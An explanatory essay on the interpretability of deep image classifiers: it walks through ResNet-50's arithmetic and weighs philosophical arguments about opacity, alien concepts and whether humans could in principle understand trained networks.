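# Are the Decisions of Deep Networks Incomprehensible to Humans, or Only Hard to Inspect?

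## What happens inside a network when it classifies an image?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. In image classification, the input is a photograph and the output is a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "keyboard". Researchers have long trained and compared these programs on ImageNet, a collection whose best-known version holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports that the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for the runner-up. Computer-vision researchers soon abandoned their hand-built methods, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021).

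The people who build a network choose the layout of its arithmetic and a procedure for adjusting it, but nobody writes a rule for recognizing cats. The adjustment procedure produces something like a rule, in the form of millions of numbers.

The example here is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Microsoft Research, introduced the family it belongs to. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million adjustable numbers and correctly labels 76 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures, according to *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020).

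### One filter, worked by hand

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel typically holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. ResNet-50 takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is a list of 150,528 numbers. Any one of these numbers gives very little information about what the picture shows. If a cat in the picture moves two pixels to the left, many of the numbers change, but the picture still shows the same cat.

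The first layer therefore compares neighbouring pixels, and it does so with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, and a weight is a number by which the network multiplies one of its inputs. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. Here is a filter for vertical edges, next to a patch of a grey image (one number per pixel) that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

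```
filter            patch
-1   0   1        10   10   200
-1   0   1        10   10   200
-1   0   1        10   10   200
```

Each row gives (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 200) = 190, so the three rows total 570. On a uniform patch of 10s, each row gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the total is 0.

The network then moves the filter along and repeats the sum at each position across the image. This sliding sum is called a convolution, and networks built on it are called convolutional networks. Over a strip whose columns hold 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, the filter yields 0, 570, 570, 0, which is zero where the strip is uniform and large at the border. Adding 50 to every pixel doesn't change these results, because the −1 and the +1 cancel, so the filter measures contrast rather than overall brightness. If the bright side is on the left, the result at the border is −570.

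The network then applies a nonlinearity to the sum, which is a function whose graph is not a straight line. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The 570 stays the same and the −570 becomes 0, so this filter now responds to edges in only one direction. The result is called an activation, which is the output of one unit of the network for a given input. The property it measures, here "dark on the left, bright on the right", is called a feature.

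The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels. Together they have 9,408 weights and produce about 803,000 activations for each image. Engineers don't put edge filters in this layer, but training tends to produce them. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) describe first-layer filters as often consisting of oriented edges and opposing colours in their Stanford lecture slides, *Image Classification with CNNs*.

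### From edges to a label

The second layer applies the same kind of sum to the activations of the first. Suppose one first-layer filter measures vertical edges, as above, and another measures horizontal edges (the same grid turned on its side). A second-layer unit can detect a corner by adding their two activations, subtracting 600, and replacing a negative result with 0. A straight vertical edge gives 570 + 0 − 600 = −30, so the unit outputs 0. If the patch contains a corner, with the four pixels at the lower right holding 200 and the other five holding 10, both filters give 380 and the unit outputs 760 − 600 = 160.

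A straight edge with more contrast can also activate the unit. An edge from 10 to 255 gives 735 on the vertical filter alone, and the unit outputs 135. "Corner detector" is a fair name for what the unit mostly does, but it doesn't accurately describe what the unit computes. Even in this toy case, where every weight is visible, the name in ordinary words is an approximation.

The nonlinearity makes the second layer useful. Without it, the second layer would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just another weighted sum, and fifty layers would be equivalent to one. A single layer amounts to one template per class, as the slides by Li and colleagues point out, and one template is a poor match for the many ways a dog can look.

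The region of the image that can influence a unit also grows with each layer. A 3 by 3 filter over the outputs of another 3 by 3 filter covers 5 by 5 pixels. Many networks add pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood, so a feature still registers if it shifts slightly. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

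Zeiler and Fergus investigated what the deeper units of such a network respond to by picking single activations in an eight-layer network and tracing each one back to the image structure that produced it. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edge and colour. In the third they found textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. The fourth layer was more specific to particular classes, with dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The tracing sometimes corrected a first impression. One set of image patches seemed to have nothing in common until the method picked out the grass in the background.

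These findings depend on people looking at pictures and naming what they see. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of the approach, but accepts the broad progression from edges through textures to objects.

The last layer turns features into scores. By then ResNet-50 has reduced the image to 2,048 activations, and the score for each of the 1,000 classes is a weighted sum of them. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With only three classes and scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for car, softmax gives about 88 percent for cat, 12 percent for dog and under 1 percent for car.

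So the percentage for "cat" also depends on the dog and car scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes that when researchers adjust an image to raise the probability of one class, the easiest way is often to make the other classes less likely. Zeiler and Fergus saw one label replace another when they slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view.

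### Where the weights come from

A new network starts with arbitrary weights, so its scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights using images that people have already labelled correctly. After the network processes an image, a loss function computes a single number that measures how bad the result was. For classification, this number is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.1 for 90 percent.

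The next step is calculus. For every weight in the network, an algorithm named backpropagation computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

This procedure is called gradient descent. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million images, averaging over 256 images for each step and taking up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the whole collection. Different parts of a network settle at different speeds. In the network Zeiler and Fergus examined, the lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

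Training doesn't reward weights for being meaningful to people, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. If units for fur and ears appear in the intermediate layers, they do so because they help lower the loss, and any other arrangement of numbers that lowered it equally would have worked as well. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton believe that deep networks excel because each layer combines the features of the layer below in many different ways to form more abstract ones. That explains why depth is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have names for the abstract features.

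Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020. According to Li and colleagues, transformers, an architecture that came from language processing, took over in 2021. Transformers combine their inputs differently, but they also consist of weights, activations and layers, and learn their weights by gradient descent.

### Three things that "pixel-level feature" can mean

People who doubt that humans can understand these networks often argue that a network uses "pixel-level features" while humans think in terms of ears and whiskers. "Pixel-level features" can mean at least three things, and the argument is much stronger under one meaning than under the others.

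The claim can refer to the raw pixel values, the 150,528 numbers the network takes as input. In that sense it is true but of little interest. Human vision also starts from the amount of light at each point, and nobody concludes from this that people's reasons for saying "cat" are incomprehensible.

A feature can be a simple local pattern, such as an edge or a texture. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, states that these depend only on pixel intensities within a small region. The filter with the −1s and 1s computes a feature of this kind, and a schoolchild can follow it. If networks used only such simple features, the difficulty of understanding a network would lie entirely in how many features it has and how the later layers combine them.

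A unit can also respond to faint patterns spread over the whole image. For example, a unit might be connected to all 150,528 input numbers, with weights of +1 and −1 in an order that looks random. If each input number is raised by 1 where the weight is +1 and lowered by 1 where it is −1, a person would see the same picture, because no number has changed by more than one step on a scale of 255. But the unit's activation rises by 150,528, compared with 570 for the stark edge in the worked example, because the tiny contributions all add up in the same direction. In *Convolutional Neural Networks*, from an Amsterdam lecture course, Gavves makes the general point that changes invisible to the naked eye can be big changes to the input as a list of numbers.

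Networks can respond strongly to patterns that people cannot recognize. *Feature Visualization* describes starting from random noise and adjusting an image step by step to raise a unit's activation. The result is mostly noise and meaningless fine-grained texture. According to the article, such patterns do not occur in real life and may arise partly from the way networks skip positions and pool activations. The experiment does not show whether networks rely on anything similar when they classify ordinary photographs, and the case for incomprehensible pixel-level features depends heavily on whether they do.

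Strictly speaking, a raw pixel value is an input, so the term "pixel-level feature" is best reserved for features defined directly on pixel values, such as a simple edge or a faint pattern across the whole image.

### A black box with nothing hidden in it

A researcher running ResNet-50 on their own computer can inspect every calculation it makes when it classifies a photograph. They can print all 25.6 million weights, record every activation, and run the same photograph again to check that the scores match. They can verify any single multiplication with a pencil. Classifying one picture takes 3.8 billion multiplications and additions, which a person would need about 120 years to check at one per second, but a machine can check them all. Many people nevertheless call trained networks black boxes. The Conversation's *What is a black box?* defines AI black boxes as systems whose internal workings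 are invisible to the user, who can examine neither the code nor the logic that produced the output. That definition fits a commercial product behind a web page, but not a network that the user can inspect this way.

Someone who has all these numbers still cannot say why the network classified the picture as a cat. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) calls deep networks mathematically "fully transparent", because every weight can be inspected. He argues that they lack an interpretation of the mathematics in terms of the network's subject matter, which would let a person grasp how the parts contribute to the result. In a formula that predicts income from age and schooling, each number belongs to a named quantity, whereas weight number 14,000,000 in ResNet-50 is identified only by its position in the network.

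Robin K. Hill (2023), on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, objects that this disappointment rests on a mistaken expectation. Hill was answering the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had written that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill replies that people do know how deep learning works, and that a network is a "white box" full of number-crunching whose results do not fit familiar concepts. Observers are puzzled that the units of a dog classifier do not match the wet nose, the ears and the fur, but Hill sees no reason why they should. People may not even know which features they use themselves; they name the fur and the ears but perhaps go by the gait or the tilt of the head. Earlier Western societies explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find units for those.

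Hill is right that nothing is concealed and that a list of human words is a poor guide to what a network should contain. The argument is weaker where Hill calls the search for meaningful units misguided. The dog faces and birds' legs that Zeiler and Fergus found suggest that training sometimes produces features that people have words for. The match is only partial, since *Feature Visualization* shows one unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, but it is still a reason to keep looking.

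The other weakness is the claim to know how deep learning works. Ruthenis (2023), in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, grants that researchers understand the architecture and the training procedure, but denies that they know which algorithms the trained weights carry out. Both authors can be right, since they are talking about different things. Researchers can know how gradient descent produced the 25.6 million weights without knowing which algorithms those weights carry out. By contrast, OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* counts the chess computer Deep Blue as a white box because its makers programmed its method into it directly. With a trained network, researchers have to work out the method after training.

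Hill's phrase about results that do not fit familiar concepts also leaves open whether people could come to understand those results, since people can learn new concepts, as they did with the chemical element. There may be an account connecting the weights of ResNet-50 to the label "cat" that a person could grasp, but that people lack the time and tools to find. In that case the decision is only hard to inspect. If no amount of time, help or equipment would give people an account they could grasp, the decision is incomprehensible, even though anyone can read the weights.

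## What would make a decision incomprehensible in principle?

One person working nonstop would need about 120 years to do ResNet-50's arithmetic for a single photograph, but a thousand people sharing the work evenly could finish in about 132 eight-hour days. Each person would receive cards with numbers on them, do the sums, replace negative totals with 0 where instructed, and pass on the results. On the last day, someone would find the label with the highest score, in this case "cat".

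The clerks would have followed and checked every step of the computation, so they could confirm that the network gives this answer for this photograph. But none of them would know why the sums favour "cat" when the photograph shows a cat. To find out whether the label would change if the cat were on grass instead of a sofa, they would have to print new cards and repeat the computation.

A person who understands the network has an account of it that is short enough to grasp and that predicts what the network does, including when somebody changes the picture or the weights. With such an account, a single clerk could answer the question about the grass in minutes.

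People can also understand a computation that they cannot follow. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program worked through 1,834 cases for more than a month, and no human can check the resulting proof step by step. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken still knew exactly what the program was doing, because it applied a method they could have used themselves. At any moment they could, in principle, have said which case it was checking and how far it had got.

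Duede and Davey then imagine a deep network that judges the same 1,834 cases and has never made a mistake on test examples. An observer might be able to tell which case the network is processing, but not how it reaches its verdict. Appel and Haken understood their computation even though it was too long to follow, whereas the clerks don't understand the one they follow. The number of calculations is therefore a weak argument for calling a network's decisions incomprehensible. It shows that the calculations are laborious to follow, and a computer can do that work.

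### What a person would have to know

Philosophers call a process opaque when a person doesn't know what matters in it, even if every step is open to inspection. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, attributes the most frequently cited definition to Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, roughly the parts that bear on whether and why its result deserves belief. It is "essentially" epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

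Whether ResNet-50 is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader considers part of the justification and another considers too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements of ResNet-50 are its 3.8 billion steps, the network is opaque to a clerk working alone, but a machine can check every step. If they are the features that separate cats from dogs and the way these features combine, the network is opaque to the engineers as well.

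Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar gap. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, but nobody would find temperature or turbulence in it just by reading the numbers, because they would need those concepts first.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton has proposed two more specific tests, which Creel quotes and criticizes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Under one, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. If "reasonable" means one eight-hour day, a person working at one step per second can complete 28,800 steps, and ResNet-50 needs about 130,000 times as many. The edge filter, with nine multiplications at each position, passes easily. But a person can follow every calculation without understanding the result.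 A network of 20,000 steps would also pass, and someone who had worked through it might still have no idea why its answer was right.

Lipton's other test is decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, each weight and each calculation. ResNet-50 passes in part, because its input numbers and many of its first-layer filters are easy to explain. Nobody knows how to explain most of the weights in later layers.

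Creel objects that working through one input does not make a whole model transparent. A program might have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and be hard to follow everywhere else. The objection also applies to ResNet-50, though all photographs pass through the same multiplications. The rectified linear units set different activations to 0 for different photographs, so a clerk who has worked through one photograph of a cat has learned little about how the network classifies the next.

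Creel proposes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Each can be present without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer and make a well-understood program give a wrong result. Finding the cause would require knowledge of that run.

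The owner of ResNet-50 can achieve run transparency by recording the photograph, the machine and every activation. Creel thinks the network lacks functional transparency because nobody knows how its learned rules produce the classification. Duede adds that it lacks structural transparency, because people cannot say how the weights carry out an algorithm they have not identified.

The vision scientist David Marr, on whose work Creel draws, distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. For the edge filter, the top level is its purpose, finding borders between dark and bright. The middle level is its method, subtracting the left column from the right. The bottom level is the arithmetic and the hardware. ResNet-50's purpose is to label photographs. Researchers also know essentially everything there is to know formally about its bottom level, as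 *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes about neural networks in general, but they don't know its method.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli uses another set of terms to describe how much of a model a person can take in. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can decipher the relationships in it one by one. A formula that predicts income from age and schooling is fathomable. A similar formula with 10,000 named quantities is only intelligible, because a person can look up what any single weight does but can't contemplate all of them at once. Deep networks are tractable, but Zerilli regards them as neither fathomable nor intelligible.

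Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, finds this unconvincing. A rule that reports "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand. The rectified linear unit is no harder to understand than a simple tax system that charges nothing below a threshold and a fixed rate above it.

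Søgaard examines five properties that people have blamed for making deep networks opaque. The networks are large, they use continuous numbers, they are nonlinear, their inner units have no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of examples in a particular order. He tests each property by adding it to a model that people find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

One of Søgaard's transparent models is a short set of nested if-then rules that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. These rules are clear even though they are nonlinear, and they would stay clear if they used an intermediate quantity that isn't in the input, such as mass calculated from volume and density. With a million branches, however, nobody could inspect the rules and explain in general why they give the answers they do. Søgaard calls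 this inference-opacity and concludes that size is enough to cause it. Training-opacity is the inability to say how the weights arose from the data. He traces it to learning in ordered batches, because two networks that start out identical can end up with different weights if they receive the same images in a different order.

As Søgaard quotes him, the philosopher Florian Boge draws a comparable distinction between "how-opacity", which concerns how a network changes in response to data, and "what-opacity", which concerns what it has learned. Greif describes how-opacity more broadly, as a lack of insight into how the model operates. For ResNet-50, what-opacity would mean not knowing which properties of cats the last 2,048 activations register. Boge believes that only deep networks have what-opacity. Søgaard doubts this, because several other kinds of learned model are also large, have inner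 quantities without assigned meanings, and learn in batches.

Søgaard's argument about size needs a qualification, because size puts something beyond human understanding only when it has no short description. A unit connected to all 150,528 input numbers of ResNet-50, with the same weight on every connection, measures the overall brightness of the picture, and "overall brightness" describes it completely. If we change half of the weights to −1 in an order that looks random, the unit is exactly as large but no longer has a short description. The compressibility of a network therefore matters more than its number of weights. Søgaard partly allows for this when he notes that some problems have no solution that depends on only a few variables.

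Søgaard holds that complexity is the only reason people cannot directly interpret what happens inside a network when it makes a prediction. All the computations are explicit, and a machine could print them out. He contrasts this with a doctor who, by coincidence, has only ever seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. If she diagnoses apnea in the next patient with bushy eyebrows, she may not know that the eyebrows influenced her, and no printout of her reasoning exists. People are more opaque than networks by this measure, yet few would call a doctor's diagnosis incomprehensible in principle.

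### Who has to understand, and how much

Humphreys' definition is relative to a person, so "incomprehensible to humans" can mean different things. One unaided person cannot understand ResNet-50, but the same is true of an airliner. Humphreys notes that even without computers, scientists divide large problems so that no one of them understands the whole.

A person with a computer is in a much better position, because the computer does the clerks' work in under a second. But without some limit on tools the question becomes trivial, because the person could predict everything ResNet-50 does by running it. To find out about the cat on the grass, they would edit the photograph and run the network again. They would get the right answer but understand the network no better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only for outside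 reasons such as the oracle's past record. Tools may therefore store, search and calculate, but people must be able to understand the resulting account.

A research community working for decades can do still more, because its members can invent concepts, teach them to students, and specialize. Specialization works as long as each person can rely on a short summary of what the other parts of the system do. It would fail for the kind of system Marr described, in which many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". If ResNet-50 were such a system, no part of it would have a useful summary, and a thousand specialists would be no better off than the thousand clerks.

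Incomprehensibility in principle sets no limit on time, help or equipment, so this generous reading of "human" is the relevant one. Essential opacity, despite its name, is a weaker condition than this. Humphreys writes that no person or group can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and he accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. Greif also reads "essential" practically, and takes opacity to be essential to the extent that people have no realistic means of overcoming their present limits. A network could therefore be essentially opaque in one decade and well understood in another.

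The answer also depends on whether people are trying to understand one decision or the whole model. An account of one decision can be short, such as the claim that the network relied on the texture of the fur, supported by a test in which altering the fur changes the label. An account of the whole model would have to cover any photograph someone might feed into it, and there are 256^150,528 possible inputs. People can understand one decision and still be baffled by the next. Conversely, Appel and Haken understood their whole program without having looked at most of its individual checks.

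Whether an account of a network is good enough also depends on how precise it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". For the unit in the worked example, "it detects corners" is a good account if an occasional error is acceptable, but a false one if it has to cover straight edges with very high contrast. Anyone who says that people can understand ResNet-50 should therefore say how many of its decisions the account covers and how closely it has to match them.

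One good account is enough to show that a decision is comprehensible, but showing that it is incomprehensible in principle requires a reason to think that no community, whatever its tools, could ever find such an account. A long run of failed attempts to find one would not establish that.

### Concepts that people could never share

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the sharpest statement of what such a reason might be. They write about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they start from two sets. One contains the concepts that a machine can use, and the other the concepts that people understand. A made-up example with four machine concepts shows the idea:

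```
machine concepts:        edge, fur, P, Q
human concepts:          edge, fur, whisker
machine concepts only:   P, Q
```

Suppose people have no word for two concepts, P and Q. This alone does not make either concept incomprehensible. People might learn P with some effort and a good explanation, as they have learned other new concepts. But if no explanation could ever convey Q in terms people grasp, and the network's computation depends on Q, then Q is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an alien concept. Humphreys had touched on the same worry in a footnote, asking how far humans could understand the categories of a non-human mind.

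The unit with random-looking weights of +1 and −1 helps to test the definition. Anyone can write down what it measures, since it adds some input numbers and subtracts the others, but reading out all 150,528 signs would take about 21 hours at two signs per second. If the signs followed a simple rule, such as plus for every third number, a person could learn the concept by learning the rule. Without a rule, the list of signs would be the only exact description, and reading it would give a person nothing they could use.

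Even then, people might learn what the unit does for the network without having the concept of what it measures. They might find that its activation is high for cats and low for dogs, and that the "cat" score falls when they set that activation to 0. Whether this knowledge counts as translating the concept depends on how much precision people demand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's phrase "effectively untranslatable" does not specify.

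They put the hope that alien concepts are rare or unimportant into two principles:

- According to the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything that matters to how an intelligence behaves, provided that it contains implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class".
- According to the Weak Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

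Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures and say they do not argue for either. They do argue that the weak principle is important, because if it is false, researchers who try to explain networks to people face an obstacle that better methods cannot remove, and should consider working on something else.

A single alien concept that mattered to a network's behaviour would refute the strong principle, but the weak principle could survive many of them, depending on what "most" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for, but they leave the details open. Even if that share were high, any particular decision might still be among those the explanation doesn't cover.

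Ayonrinde and Jaburi also do not define the "explanatory complexity class", which is meant to group intelligences by the difficulty of the explanations they can handle. Without a definition, we cannot tell whether people and a given network belong to the same class. The principles probably do not cover ResNet-50, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce the idea with general intelligences in mind and ResNet-50 only labels photographs. They add that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", in which case the network may contain little explanatory knowledge to extract.

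A network could be incomprehensible because it uses concepts that people cannot acquire, but a bag of heuristics could be incomprehensible even if every concept in it were familiar. Suppose ResNet-50 used 10,000 rules of thumb, each about something as ordinary as an edge or a patch of fur, and combined them with no overall plan. A person could understand any one of the rules, but there might be no account of the whole that was short enough to grasp.

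### The argument from universality

The principles are modelled on the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. This view is based on a result about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and showed that one such machine, called universal, can imitate every other if given suitable instructions. A faster computer finishes sooner, and one with more memory can take on larger tasks, but no more advanced kind of machine is needed.

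Deutsch argues that explanation works the same way, and that a mind able to create and criticize explanations at all has no fixed limit on which ones it can reach. Minds may differ in speed and memory, but people can make up for that with time, notebooks and computers. On this view, if some mind could understand the concept Q, people could too, so Q would not be alien.

The history of science gives the argument some support. Schoolchildren now learn concepts that nobody used to have, such as temperature and the chemical element. But this record contains only successes. If there were truths that people could not understand, nobody could list them as failures.

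With enough paper, the clerks can carry out any computation that a computer can, so they are universal in Turing's sense. Yet they carry out all of ResNet-50's computation without understanding it. The analogy therefore has a gap, because computational universality guarantees only that people can follow a network's computation. The claim that they can also understand it needs a separate argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this work remains to be done, and call on others to define explanatory universality and to prove or refute the principles.

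Another objection is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, whereas Turing's machine has an unlimited tape. Writing things down on paper lets a person store more, but it doesn't increase how much they can consider together. Someone with perfect notes on 10,000 features could look up any of them and still be unable to see how they jointly produce the label "cat".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have limited memory, speed and attention. According to the strong principle, people could still understand these systems with enough time, memory devices, cognitive tools and "good, concise explanations". Memory devices and tools are fair additions, but it is not fair to assume concise explanations, because whether they exist is the question in dispute.

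A better reply is that people routinely get around their small working memory by grouping. A practised reader takes in words instead of letters, and an engineer thinks of a pump without thinking of each screw. If the 10,000 features fell into 20 groups with clear jobs, and each group into smaller ones, a person could move between the levels without holding more than a few items in mind, so limited memory would be no barrier in principle. If the features had no such grouping, more time and paper would not produce one. Whether a grouping exists depends on the network, so we can't establish it from Deutsch's argument about human abilities, even if that argument is sound. Complexity theorists have proved results about how hard short accounts can be to find, but finding out whether a particular network has one largely requires experiment.

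## How does a trained network differ from other complex systems?

Many systems are too big for one person to hold in mind, but people rarely call them incomprehensible. People can explain how airliners fly without knowing every part, and why a sealed bottle of air may burst when heated without tracking every molecule. The table compares ResNet-50 with four other kinds of system.

| System | Do people know the rules its parts follow? | Can they record its exact state? | Do they have a short account of how the whole works? |
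|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Yes | Largely | Yes, from its designers |
| Weather | Yes | No | Yes, in outline |
| Gas | Yes | No | Yes, in terms of temperature and pressure |
| Brain | In part | No | For a few functions |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Yes | Only in fragments |

Engineers know far more about the details of ResNet-50 than meteorologists know about any storm, but they lack an account of how the network works as a whole. The other systems suggest several ways people develop such an account.

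### Systems that people designed in parts

Engineers designing an airliner's landing gear need to know the aircraft's weight and landing speed, but they can ignore the wiring of the reading lights. Simon (1962) explains why this division of labour works in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible.

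His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is equally warm.

Suppose a building has ten rooms with ten cubicles each. At first an observer needs 100 thermometers to track the temperature, but after a few hours ten are enough, because each room now affects its neighbours only through its overall temperature. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions between cubicles, the observer could not take this shortcut. Simon suspects that complex systems without such a structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because people would have to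 calculate the interactions of all their elementary parts.

Simon also has an argument for why nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though they are a tiny fraction of conceivable systems. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts, then combines the groups, so he loses little work. Tempus builds each watch in one go. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call while either man adds a part, Tempus finishes roughly one attempt in 23,000, and Simon estimates that he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Evolution faces a similar problem, so the complex systems it produces tend to consist of stable smaller units.

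This argument doesn't carry over well to gradient descent. All of a network's parts are in place before training starts, each step adjusts all the weights together, and nothing falls apart between steps. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the lower layers settled before the upper ones, which looks a little like assembly in stages, but a layer is not a self-contained unit like a landing gear. Researchers have found parts with identifiable functions in some image networks, but they had to search for them because no designer had planned or documented them.

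An operating system is closer to ResNet-50, because it too consists entirely of instructions to a computer. Its programmers divide it into modules for jobs such as storing files and sharing out memory. A programmer can save a document by calling the file module, without knowing where on the disk the text will go. Software is often less tidy, and Konrad Hinsen writes on his blog that the architecture Simon described is not common in software. Even so, somebody wrote each line of a tangled program for a reason, which a colleague can often recover from the comments, the manual or the author. There is no such reason to recover for an individual weight in ResNet-50, because the weights were set by training and not chosen by a person.

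### Weather: known laws, unknown state

Weather is hard to predict because small errors grow. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, credit Edward Lorenz's 1963 work on atmospheric convection with the first thorough study of this effect. They illustrate it with a formula that biologists use as a model of population growth:

new value = 4 × old value × (1 − old value)

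Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 give nearly equal results after one step (0.9996 and 0.9984) but very different ones after ten (about 0.53 and 0.996). Someone who knew the law perfectly but could measure the starting value only to the nearest hundredth would be unable to predict the tenth value. Forecasters have the same problem because they can never measure the whole atmosphere exactly.

A meteorologist can explain why a cold front brings rain but cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day three months from now. The difficulty with ResNet-50 is the reverse, because its owner can get the exact answer for any photograph by running the network but cannot explain that answer.

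### A hundred lines of code, millions of weights

People do know a short description of the program that trained ResNet-50. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Researchers understand this code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems, but they have no comparable understanding of the trained network.

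Simon distinguishes between a blueprint, which describes a thing, and a recipe, which describes how to make it. "All points at the same distance from a given point" is a blueprint for a circle. "Fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other" is a recipe for one, and anyone who reads it can picture the circle. Training code is also a recipe, but nobody can read it and picture the weights it will produce.

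Lillicrap and Kording believe that this is more than a temporary gap. Their argument runs as follows.

1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it. At least, nobody has yet found another way.
2. Some tasks have a compact solution. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses.
3. Other tasks have no known compact solution. People have long tried to distil the game of Go into instructional books, with little success. After any small number of rules, the rules left out still contain a lot of information about how to play better.
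4. Recognizing the objects of the world belongs with Go, because the world is full of details that follow from no general principle. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system can only learn such facts one by one.
5. A network that recognizes objects well must therefore store a large amount of detail in its weights, and no short description can replace them.

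The third step partly relies on the number of possible games. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has perhaps 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices each. A rule that excluded half of them would leave 5 × 10^1599, so it would hardly help.

A game can have a short solution even if there are a huge number of ways to play it out. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of a billion, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The number of possible games is enormous, but a player can play perfectly by leaving a multiple of four stones whenever possible. People have searched for a short set of rules for perfect play in Go for a long time without finding one, which is better evidence that none exists than the number of possible games, though it isn't proof.

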